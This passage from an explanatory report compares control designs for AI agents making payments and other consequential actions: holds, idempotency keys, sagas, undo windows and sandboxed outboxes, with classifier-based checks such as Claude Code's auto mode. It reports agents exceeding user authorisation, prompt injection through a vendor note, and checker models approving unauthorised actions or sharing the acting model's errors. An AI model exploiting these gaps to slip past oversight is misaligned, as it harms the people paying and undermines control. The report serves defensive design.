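The `key` in the code is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a receiving system recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. If the connection fails after Alice's approval is in the ledger, the payment service can resend the payment with the same key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry under one approval has the same key.

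The opposite failure, in which the bank pays but the result never reaches the company's ledger, is harder to handle. The next program to read the ledger finds no payment. In the guarded-commit design, the system then either blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review. Blocking is safer for a payment because a new approval creates a new record with a new hash, and therefore a new key, so the bank would treat the second request as a separate payment.

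An idempotency key works only if the receiving system supports it. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) warn in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, that software cannot assume an unfamiliar server will support the key. The draft lists Stripe, Adyen, PayPal, Square and the UK's Open Banking standard among those with some version of it, under various names. Under the draft, the server would return an error if a client reused a key with different payment details or sent a retry while the first request was still running. A manufacturer needs to ask its bank whether it supports such keys and how long it stores them.

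A retry can duplicate a payment if the original request's key has expired. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response to each key and returns it for every retry. Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. Suppose a payment goes out at five on Friday afternoon and no response comes back. A clerk who clicks "retry" on Monday morning could pay the supplier twice, even with the original key.

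Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to retry only within the first 24 hours, using the same key and details, and after that to look up what happened. The manufacturer's screen could likewise replace the "retry" button with "check with the bank" after a day. The second version of Stripe's API has a 30-day window and, where possible, finishes failed work when it receives a retry.

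An error message doesn't show that a payment failed, either. Stripe warns that a request can take effect even though the server returns a general error (code 500). In the first version of Stripe's API, a retry with the same key returns the saved error, so retrying won't show whether the money moved. Stripe suggests attaching the company's own identifier to each request. If the manufacturer uses the ID of the pending record, staff can match a payment they discover later to its approval.

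An idempotency key also does not prevent a double payment when two separate proposals are for the same debt. If the AI system reads an invoice once as an email attachment and again as a scanned letter, it may create two pending records, and two reviewers may approve one each. The payments have different keys, so both go out. Deriving the key from the supplier's name and invoice number would prevent this for as long as the bank stores the key, but it would also block the second of two equal instalments paid on the same day. A rule in the company's ledger that the payments on an invoice cannot add up to more than its total would catch the duplicate and still allow instalments.

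### Reusing an earlier approval

A guarded commit can reuse a past decision so that reviewers do not have to decide many similar cases separately. It can do this only if the company's rules are unchanged, the new case matches the old one in every detail the company has declared relevant, and the first reviewer's authority is still valid. The system then adds an approval record for the new payment and links it to the original decision. If any condition is not met, the system sends the case to a person.

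It is hard to decide which details are relevant. Suppose the manufacturer pays $6,000 in rent each month to the same account. If the comparison includes the date, no two payments match, and reusing an approval saves no work. If it leaves the date out, a second rent payment in the same month also matches.

Automatic rules can further reduce the number of human reviews. For each rule, Bindschaedler and colleagues require the company to state which cases it covers, what its checks test, which mistakes they cannot detect and how to reverse the result. Reviewers' past agreement with a rule is not enough to justify it.

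### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues drew their evidence from artificial plans and public records of past decisions. They did not test a live payment system or compare their design with any approval process in use.

In the first test, the validator correctly classified all 999 generated plans, each with branching routes to an action. Some plans were sound, and others lacked an approval, had the wrong type of approval or had an approval on only some of the routes. This shows that the algorithm finds the faults it was written to find, but not that a company's plan would include every route by which its money can leave.

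The 271,035 records of past decisions covered code changes written by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles and suggestions from a writing assistant. The data included the approved item in 252,386 cases, and the software reproduced the item's hash in all of them. The researchers then replayed the decisions to measure how many human reviews the system could have skipped and how often its result would have differed from the person's decision.

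| Past decisions | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes (33,056) | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations (236,532) | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions (1,447) | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% (no rule) | 27.6% |

The disagreement columns include cases that still went to a person, so they understate how often the shortcuts differed from the person's decision. Among skipped reviews, with reuse and rules both on, the results differed about 1% of the time for code changes, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions.

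One translation rule caused much of the disagreement with human decisions. It skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if the terms matched a glossary and the structure was intact. Adding the rule avoided another 8.21% of all reviews but added disagreements in 5.20% of all cases, so about 63% of the cases it let through differed from the human decision (5.20 ÷ 8.21). The people in this data had either approved or edited each translation, so a disagreement generally means that someone had changed text the rule would have published as it was.

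Some of those edits may have been matters of taste, so the figure is not an error rate. The researchers tried to classify 25,004 disagreements among skipped translation reviews but could do so for only 13.8%, mostly awkward wording that people had smoothed and phrases they had moved. Still, about 12,300 of the disagreements came from the rule, all in passages that had passed its checks. A company that plans to skip review whenever an invoice matches an order should first run the rule on old invoices and count how often reviewers changed or rejected the ones that match. The approval records help because they show which rule let each case through.

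The reuse figures also measure only how often the same case came up again. They don't establish how often a company could safely reuse the earlier answer, because the public data did not show whether the original reviewers had the authority to decide. An invoice with new bank details would rarely match an earlier one, so reuse would save little work on the payments that most need a reviewer.

### Comparing the approval with the outgoing request

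A guarded commit depends on the company's own software preparing the final payment. Some AI agents work in a web browser and fill in payment forms on other companies' websites, which can change the form after the user has approved it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this case. When the user approves, the browser stores the payee and the amount. As the payment request leaves, the browser reads both from the request and compares them with the stored values, ignoring differences such as capital letters and spaces. If either has changed, the browser stops the payment and asks the user again.

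Before the user approves, the card also displays the payee, amount and destination that the browser finds in the form, in a part of the browser window that the website cannot alter. An ordinary confirmation may instead repeat the label on a button or the agent's own description, both of which a dishonest website can influence. The card marks a payment as high risk if the user's instructions never mentioned the payee or the amount, and its most prominent button is "Deny".

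Irshad and colleagues tested this on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 ordinary tasks, with five language models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without any confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and none with the card. The agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks with the card, compared with 80% without any confirmation. In one scenario, the website changed the payee after the approval. The payment had looked correct when it was approved, so only the comparison with the outgoing request stopped that attack.

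No people took part, and no real money moved. A program stood in for the user and rejected every payment that the card marked as high risk, so the zero shows that the software detected these attacks, not that a tired clerk would have read the warning. The 72% likewise depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated user to respond to a misleading label. The evidence for comparing payee and amount is stronger, since the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Alice's screen at the manufacturer should therefore take the amount and account number from the payment that the payment service will send, not from the AI system's summary of it.

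### Releasing a credential only after approval

Link, Stripe's digital wallet, includes a service that gives an AI agent a payment credential only after the customer approves the purchase. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the steps using the purchase of a $35 book. The agent creates a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. The request expires if the customer doesn't approve it on Link's website or app within 30 minutes. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card number. Link keeps the customer's real card number, so the agent can't pay without approval.

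The approval is for a specific amount. If shipping raises the price, the agent must submit the new total and the customer must approve again. If Link cannot raise the amount, the request can still be used for the original amount. A charge above the approved amount requires a new spend request. Each request can also have an idempotency key, so that a repeated message doesn't create a second request for the same book.

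For some sellers, Link issues a payment token instead of a card number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token works for only one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time, and the agent can revoke it. Stripe also advises developers to write card details to a protected file, because anything the agent prints may remain in its transcripts and logs.

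This protects the credential better than it ensures that the customer understands the purchase. The agent writes the description the customer reads and, for card payments, supplies the seller's name. An agent that has misread the request could describe the wrong book convincingly. The approved amount would limit the loss, but the customer would have agreed to the wrong purchase.

Services may also be moving away from requiring a separate approval for each purchase. When Stripe launched the service, Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that a person had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. Link's help page describes approving the amount of every purchase with a passkey, face or fingerprint. But Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* also describes an option to "approve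 a budget and let your agent handle the rest". A budget limits the total loss, but nobody checks each payee. If the manufacturer approved a monthly budget of $500,000 for supplier payments, the fraudulent $48,200 payment would fit within it.

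## The case for acting first and reversing mistakes

A company that approves a monthly budget instead of each purchase accepts that some bad payments will go out and need correcting later. Those who favour acting first would deliberately accept the same risk for most consequential actions. The AI system would carry out each action immediately, and the company would put its effort into noticing and reversing mistakes.

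Advocates of acting first point out that a hold delays every action to catch a few mistakes. Suppose an online shop's AI system issues 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $30, and gets 50 of them wrong. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each refund, the shop pays for 333 hours of work to prevent about $1,500 in mistakes, and 9,950 customers wait for money the shop owes them. Any business whose AI system takes many small, mostly correct actions has the same problem.

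Waiting can also prolong the harm, as with the overnight repair that waited seven hours for an engineer. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents that repair cloud computing failures without asking an engineer. They argue that people approving each step can hardly keep up with the number of failures.

Another argument is that a company needs a way to reverse mistakes even if it holds every action for review, because reviewers will approve some bad ones. Reversal can still help if someone notices the mistake later, perhaps through information that didn't exist at the time of the decision, such as a complaint from an unpaid supplier. A shop that reverses a few refunds every week also knows that its procedure works, whereas a company that relies on its reviewers may first test its own in an emergency.

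Acting first depends on someone noticing the mistake in time and on the reversal working. A company that takes this approach therefore has to use some of the time it saves on review to check its accounts every day.

### Splitting a process into reversible steps

The standard method for planning reversals comes from databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction that runs for hours can keep other programs waiting for the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that finished.

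For an order at the online shop, the saga could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a coffee machine | Return it to stock |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card $180 | Refund $180 |
| 3 | Email a confirmation | Email a cancellation notice |

If *T* stands for an action and *C* for its compensating action, a failure at step *j* leads to this sequence:

*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

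If the bank declines the card, step 2 has changed nothing, so the shop only returns the machine to stock. If the confirmation email fails, a shop following the formula would refund the customer and then return the machine to stock. A sensible shop would try the email again first, since the customer has paid and wants the machine.

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters when a compensating action fails. If the shop returns the machine to stock first and the refund then fails, it might sell the machine to someone else while still holding the first customer's money. If it refunds the customer first and the return to stock fails, one machine stays unsold until somebody corrects the count.

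Reversing a saga's steps doesn't undo all their effects, because each step is visible to everyone as soon as it commits. Before one customer's order is reversed, another may see "sold out" and buy elsewhere. The first customer's card statement may show both a charge and a refund.

Sagas have a larger gap when an AI system starts the process. A saga reverses itself when a step fails, but the steps often all succeed even when the AI system has made a mistake. Suppose the system misreads a customer's question about the coffee machine as an order. The shop has the machine, the bank accepts the charge and the email arrives, so nothing triggers the compensating actions until a person or an automatic check notices that the order was wrong.

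### Who writes the recovery step

In the shop's saga, a programmer writes the three compensating actions in advance, but an AI agent may choose its own steps. Three recent systems prepare a reversal for each step in different ways.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each action with its reversal when it builds the workflow, before carrying anything out. In one example, a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, a language model drafts itineraries and the traveller chooses one. The system then lists five bookings with a cancellation for each. If the Cologne hotel is full, it cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, paying any fees, and replans the affected part. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM's recovery logic as generated by the language model, so a mistake by the model could affect the cancellation as well as the booking.

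SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and completed steps outside the model. Chang and Geng's tests suggest why this is necessary. They gave four language models problems about getting relatives to a Thanksgiving dinner and friends to a wedding, then changed the facts partway through. In one case, a driver had reached the airport at 12:40, but when a traffic alert came at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which he had not yet set out. An agent that loses track of completed steps could cancel a booking it never made or fail to cancel one it did make. But the tests covered only planning, in March 2025, with models that are now old. No airline or hotel received a cancellation, so the tests provide no evidence of how often one would succeed.

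In STRATUS, the developers provide a matching undo for every kind of command that changes the cloud system, and the software saves the details as each command runs. It refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. An undo program works back through the stack of saved changes, starting with the most recent.

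STRATUS undoes a repair if it leaves the cloud system in a worse state than before. It scores the state with a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. It compares the scores after the whole repair, which can have at most 20 commands, so a repair can make things worse along the way and still be kept. In one example, the score rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the score rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the starting state.

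Chen, Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated cloud failures. On a set of 13 repair problems, STRATUS solved nine, compared with six for the best of the other agents using the same model, GPT-4o. They then tested STRATUS with parts of its design removed. It solved two problems when it had only one attempt at each, and three when it could try again but not undo its failed attempts. Undoing a failed repair therefore limited the damage and also helped the next attempt by giving it a clean start.

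STRATUS had a 50% success rate on a second set of 18 problems, but in eight problems it benefited from a quirk of the test, in which restarting a program made the fault disappear. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that includes STRATUS, finds that the evidence for such methods comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

This design would work badly for payments. STRATUS can measure within minutes whether a repair has worked, but a payment to a fraudster looks like any other payment until the supplier complains. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changes involving outside parties are difficult to undo perfectly. Their rule would require STRATUS to refuse a bank transfer it could not reverse.

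In POLAR, a human expert, whom Kang and colleagues call a curator, writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent makes a change, the software searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score up to 1, a reversal with a cost scores less, and an action that permanently uses something up or has an outside effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

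For the $48,200 payment, a curator might start with a score of 0.38, because British businesses recovered 38% of their losses from this kind of fraud. That score would block the payment. The score measures only whether an action can be reversed, not whether it is dangerous, so the same rule would also block the shop's confirmation email. The email scores 0 because nobody can unsend it, even though a mistaken one would do little harm.

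Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and business. POLAR raised the average task score in eight combinations. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, were for four of the weaker models on airline tasks. The two models with the best airline scores did worse on those tasks with POLAR, and both lost more than 0.20 on retail tasks. An adapted version of SagaLLM's approach improved seven of the 18 combinations.

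These scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented. They suggest that blocking every action that lacks a good reversal hinders capable agents. POLAR also only plans the reversal, without carrying it out to see whether it works.

### Working in a copy and queuing what goes out

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design between holding each action and acting at once. The agent works through a whole task without stopping, but the results don't take effect until the end. Changes to files and settings go into a shadow state, a private copy that the agent can read and edit as if it were the original. Messages, network requests and other outward effects wait in a queue called the effect outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the task as a whole, then either copies the changes into the real files and releases the queue, or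 discards both. It can also hold a particular action for a person's approval.

Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless alone. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' main example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary to the team's chat. Reading logs and posting updates are both part of the job, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which earlier result each new one came from, so it can trace the message to the log even if the summary doesn't repeat the key exactly.

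The invoice example is similar. Reading the supplier's email, updating the supplier's file and preparing a payment are all routine. A check of the whole task could find that the payment depends on a new account number from an unverified email. Under one of Cordon's rules, untrusted material cannot justify a sensitive change unless the check specifically allows it. At that point, the supplier's file would still have the old number and the payment would still be in the queue.

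*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis. Its agent saves only results that pass a check and discards failed attempts so they can't influence later ones.

The main test of Cordon used 45 tasks, each of which led to a harmful action. Chen, Dong and colleagues combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file
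- doing so through an ordinary-looking command
- sending out a secret from the session
- sending out something derived from a secret
- deleting many files at once

The tasks came from six areas, including customer support and office work. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped the action in every task, while the researchers' adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, missed it in 26 and detected it in five only after it had taken effect.

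The result is impressive, but the researchers chose the tasks to represent risks that Cordon's rules address, and none of the five risks is a payment to the wrong person. Every task was also harmful, so a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary tasks from two other test sets. The success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on the first set, and 100% either way on the second. Cordon evidently doesn't block everything, but these tests don't establish how many legitimate payments it would stop.

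The overhead depended on what happened to the risky actions:

| How the 45 tasks ran | Average time per task | Change from no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 seconds | |
| Cordon, all approvals granted | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% |
| Cordon, risky actions rejected | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% |
| Cordon, a mixture of both | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% |

Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon was about 25% to 28% faster than no protection. Much of the saving came from stopping harmful tasks early, so a company shouldn't expect it on ordinary work. The figures imply that approvals took about 12 seconds per task when all were granted. The delay would be much longer in a finance department where records can wait for days.

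Chen, Dong and colleagues separately tested how well Cordon discards a failed task's changes. In 15 trials, it took a median of about 4 milliseconds, left no stray changes and allowed the work to resume every time. The standard restore and reset commands in Git, which programmers use to track versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not resume in any trial. With a clean-up command added, it could resume in 12 of 15. Discarding a copy is easier than repairing the original, which supports Cordon's approach for anything a company stores itself.

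The shadow copy cannot cover everything, because Cordon controls only actions that go through it. Cordon either rejects tools whose effects it cannot detect or records that they crossed its boundary. Once it releases a payment from the queue, the payment is as hard to recover as any other. An agent also can't finish a task while the payment is queued if its next step depends on the bank's reference number.

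The shop would still need its saga. Cordon could hold the card charge and the confirmation email until it had checked the whole order, but the bank might decline the charge after release. The shop would then have to cancel the email and return the coffee machine to stock.

### Undo windows

In an undo window, an action waits briefly and then takes effect unless someone stops it. Email programs with an "undo send" button work this way. The program hasn't sent the message yet, so cancelling it is easy and leaves nothing to correct.

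An undo window can look the same as a hold on a reviewer's screen, with a pending payment, a deadline and a button to reject it. The difference is what happens when nobody responds:

```
when the deadline passes without an answer:
    hold:         record.status = "expired"
    undo window:  record.status = "released by timer"
```

Unlike a hold, which requires someone's approval, an undo window lets an action go through unless someone rejects it. NBH Bank has an undo window in this sense, because it pays any cheque that the customer hasn't rejected.

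The payment in the example has the status "released by timer" so that nobody reading the record mistakenly thinks a person approved it. If the payment service's commit check requires a named person's approval, it would block a payment released this way, so the company has to decide which kinds of payment can go out without that approval.

The window also has to be long enough for someone to use it. Kurz and colleagues' condition for monitoring applies here too, so a 30-minute window is too short if staff need 65 minutes to stop a payment. An overnight window protects no better than a short one if nobody is at work. The company could count only working hours, or switch to a hold when no reviewer is on duty.

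Undo windows suit actions that are usually right and would do limited harm if wrong, but are awkward to take back. A shop could delay its confirmation emails by ten minutes, so that an order cancelled within that time needs no second email. An insurer could hold the day's denial letters until the afternoon post, which would give staff a few hours to withdraw one. But the delay would not protect a household whose letter nobody checked.

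### When the reversal fails

The most serious objection to acting first is that a compensating action can also fail. A customer may have closed the card before a shop tries to send the refund to it. A hotel may refuse a late cancellation, or a person who received money by mistake may have spent it.

A reversal can also happen twice, if the shop retries a refund after the bank's reply gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a server carried out an agent's action but its reply got lost, and simple retries duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Idempotency keys prevented this in both payment tasks, but half of the twelve tasks involved servers with no protection against duplicates. The tests used small models and covered only faults during original actions. The paper lists faults during a compensating action, such as a refund, as a separate, untested category.

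Restoring the AI agent itself can cause similar trouble. If a company restores an agent to a state saved before a payment, the agent may make the payment again. It may also regain a permission that the company had since withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes attacks that exploit these problems. According to the survey, researchers often propose ways to roll back an agent's actions but almost never measure how well they work.

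Supporters of acting first can answer part of the objection by treating each reversal as carefully as the original action. The shop can give the refund its own record and idempotency key, and query the bank before retrying. If the refund still fails, the software should stop and keep the coffee machine reserved for the customer, who has paid for it. Finance staff then need a screen that lists which steps the software has reversed and which remain, and lets them complete the refund another way, such as by bank transfer.

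Reversals need limits on who can start them. A refund sends money out of the company, so a fraudster can profit by persuading the AI system that an order was a mistake. A shop might let the system refund small charges to the original card on its own, but require a person's approval before a refund goes anywhere else.

Careful design cannot make an outsider return money. The shop can put a machine back in stock by changing its own records, and it can retry until the change succeeds, but the manufacturer has no such control over $48,200 in a stranger's account.

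## The case for full automation with automatic checks

A company can't be sure of recovering money sent to a stranger's account, so if it doesn't want to hold every payment, it has good reason to stop bad ones before they leave. Advocates of full automation would use a single-step design with no human review, in which automatic checks allow or block each payment and allowed payments go out immediately.

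Full automation is faster and more consistent than human review. If the supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, the manufacturer loses a $964 discount when a $48,200 invoice sits in a reviewer's queue until the eleventh day. Automatic checks remove that queue, so holidays and busy weeks don't delay payments. They also apply a $50,000 limit the same way to the nine-hundredth payment of the day as to the first, while a reviewer gets tired.

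Positive pay is an established example of automatic payment processing. The bank checks each cheque against the customer's list of issued cheques, automatically pays those that match, and holds the exceptions.

Positive pay also can't catch a mistake that is already in the company's own records, because it checks payments against those records. If the manufacturer believes a false invoice and writes a cheque to the fraudster, that cheque is on the list and the bank pays it.

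### Fixed limits

A fixed limit compares one detail of a payment with a value the company has set. The manufacturer might allow at most $50,000 per payment, only accounts on an approved list, and one payment per supplier per week. Even a persuasive email cannot create an exception to these limits.

A $50,000 limit would let the fraudulent payment through, while a $25,000 limit would stop it but also block every genuine invoice of that size. The weekly limit would allow the payment if it was the supplier's first that week. The approved list would stop it only if the AI system can't edit the list. If the system replaces the account number in the supplier's file before the check reads that file, the two numbers will match and the payment will pass the check.

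*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing limits on what AI agents can do, checks each action with a core program whose functions have mathematical proofs. It also counts an attempt against a quota even when the outcome is unknown, so a lost reply from the bank can't make room for another payment. The proofs concern how the software applies the company's rules, but the company still has to write the right rules and decide which sources to trust. Even a trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote.

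### Rules about the type of action

Other rules depend on what the AI system is trying to do. The manufacturer might let it pay invoices but never change a supplier's bank details. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has such rules for its browser extension. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, financial transactions and trades among actions Claude may not take in any mode. But *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, also from Anthropic, says that Claude asks before making a purchase, so a company that relies on the ban should test whether its version enforces it.

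Banning the AI system from changing bank details would stop the fraud in the invoice example, but staff would then have to make every genuine change themselves.

Such rules can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but instructions planted in a vendor's note have already influenced the agent's work. Similarly, if the manufacturer banned changes to bank details but let the system add new suppliers, the system could add the fraudster as a supplier, approve the invoice and pay it without breaking the ban. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns about AI systems that can do all three. A rule against paying any supplier that the same system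 added would close this gap.

### A second model as the judge

A second model can judge cases that no rule covers. It reads each proposed action and decides whether the action fits what the company asked for. *ToolFence* (2026) can also label each value for the judging model as coming from the user, a named tool or the acting model. If the judging model is unsure, the default is to deny the action.

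For the invoice, the label would show that the new account number came from an email, not from the manufacturer's staff. That is a useful warning, but genuine suppliers also announce new bank details by email. If a fraudulent email looks like a genuine one, the judging model has to allow both or block both, because it can't phone the supplier.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews them instead.

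According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require the agent to ask the user first. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code normally removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, and hostile text from a web page could reach the classifier. But without those results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

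The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

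By default, the classifier blocks actions such as:

- running code downloaded from the internet
- sending sensitive data outside the company
- changing live systems
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- granting access rights

A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action. "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a branch of shared code, because it doesn't name the branch. A similar rule for payments would require staff to name the new account, not just tell the system to pay the invoice.

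Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

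Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary. Summer Yue believes compaction erased an instruction she gave her email agent. Anthropic advises users who need a guaranteed limit to write a deny rule.

### From preview to default

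Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March 2026, in a post that SQ Magazine reproduced. The feature began as a research preview for the Team plan, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments.

After tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did, Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

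An update on 22 October extended the auto mode default beyond programming. The rollout was to start the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic says that on Enterprise plans, tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, still start in manual mode except in the Chrome side panel.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that Cowork combines the classifier with a setting for each tool. In auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" runs unless the automated check flags the action. A tool set to "Always allow" skips that check too, unless the tool's maker has marked it as destructive. If a user chooses "Always allow" for a payment tool that is not marked as destructive, neither a person nor a model checks the payments. With "Always ask", a person decides instead of the automated check.

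Anthropic has promoted automatic approval widely, but it makes an exception for actions like the $48,200 payment. For Cowork tasks that involve money, it advises users to stay close and review the work, or to consider manual mode. It also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. An engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams.

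### When the checker makes the same mistake

The main objection to using a second model as a check is that it may make the same mistakes as the acting model. If both misclassify a fraudster's email as legitimate, the check won't catch the fraud.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this risk. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of bad payments that the acting model accepts, *p*<sub>2</sub> the share that the checker accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

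*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose two models check every payment and each accepts 10% of the bad ones. If their errors were unrelated, 1% of bad payments would get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, 4.2% and 3.3% of bad payments would get past both models. The study had 15 models judge true-or-false claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

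Choosing a checker from another model family therefore may not help much. In the tests, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A more accurate checker may help more. In the payment example, halving the checker's error rate to 5% lowers the rate of shared mistakes to 2.9% if the correlation stays at 0.36. But the correlation might rise, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

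Defenders reply that a checker can work from different information and instructions, even if a similar model runs it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The ten models they tested judged the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when it appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed planted instructions. Auto mode avoids this setup by giving the classifier a separate request without the agent's explanations.

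Using a separate classifier still doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the agent's. As *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out, Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more information about its surroundings, but nobody measured whether its errors became less like the agent's. Anthropic also replies that an imperfect classifier can be much safer than no check at all. That argument is reasonable for programmers who would otherwise switch off every prompt, but it is a weak reason to remove a careful reviewer.

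Two models can also fail together because neither was given the rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. During the original tasks, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' results. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files without specifying that it should delete only the user's own.

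The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the missing rules:

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved | With the rules stated | Authorised actions blocked | With the rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The acting agents also improved, proposing no unauthorised action in 384 runs when they repeated the operations tasks with the rules stated. The researchers had chosen deliberately vague tasks and then supplied complete rules, so a company should expect a smaller improvement from stating its own rules. Switching to a stronger checking model didn't reliably help.

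Stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model will enforce it. In one run, Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and approved 16 of them anyway, nearly always on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A fixed limit doesn't allow such exceptions. The results also weaken the argument that automatic checks are consistent, because Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

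### How far the comparison with payments holds

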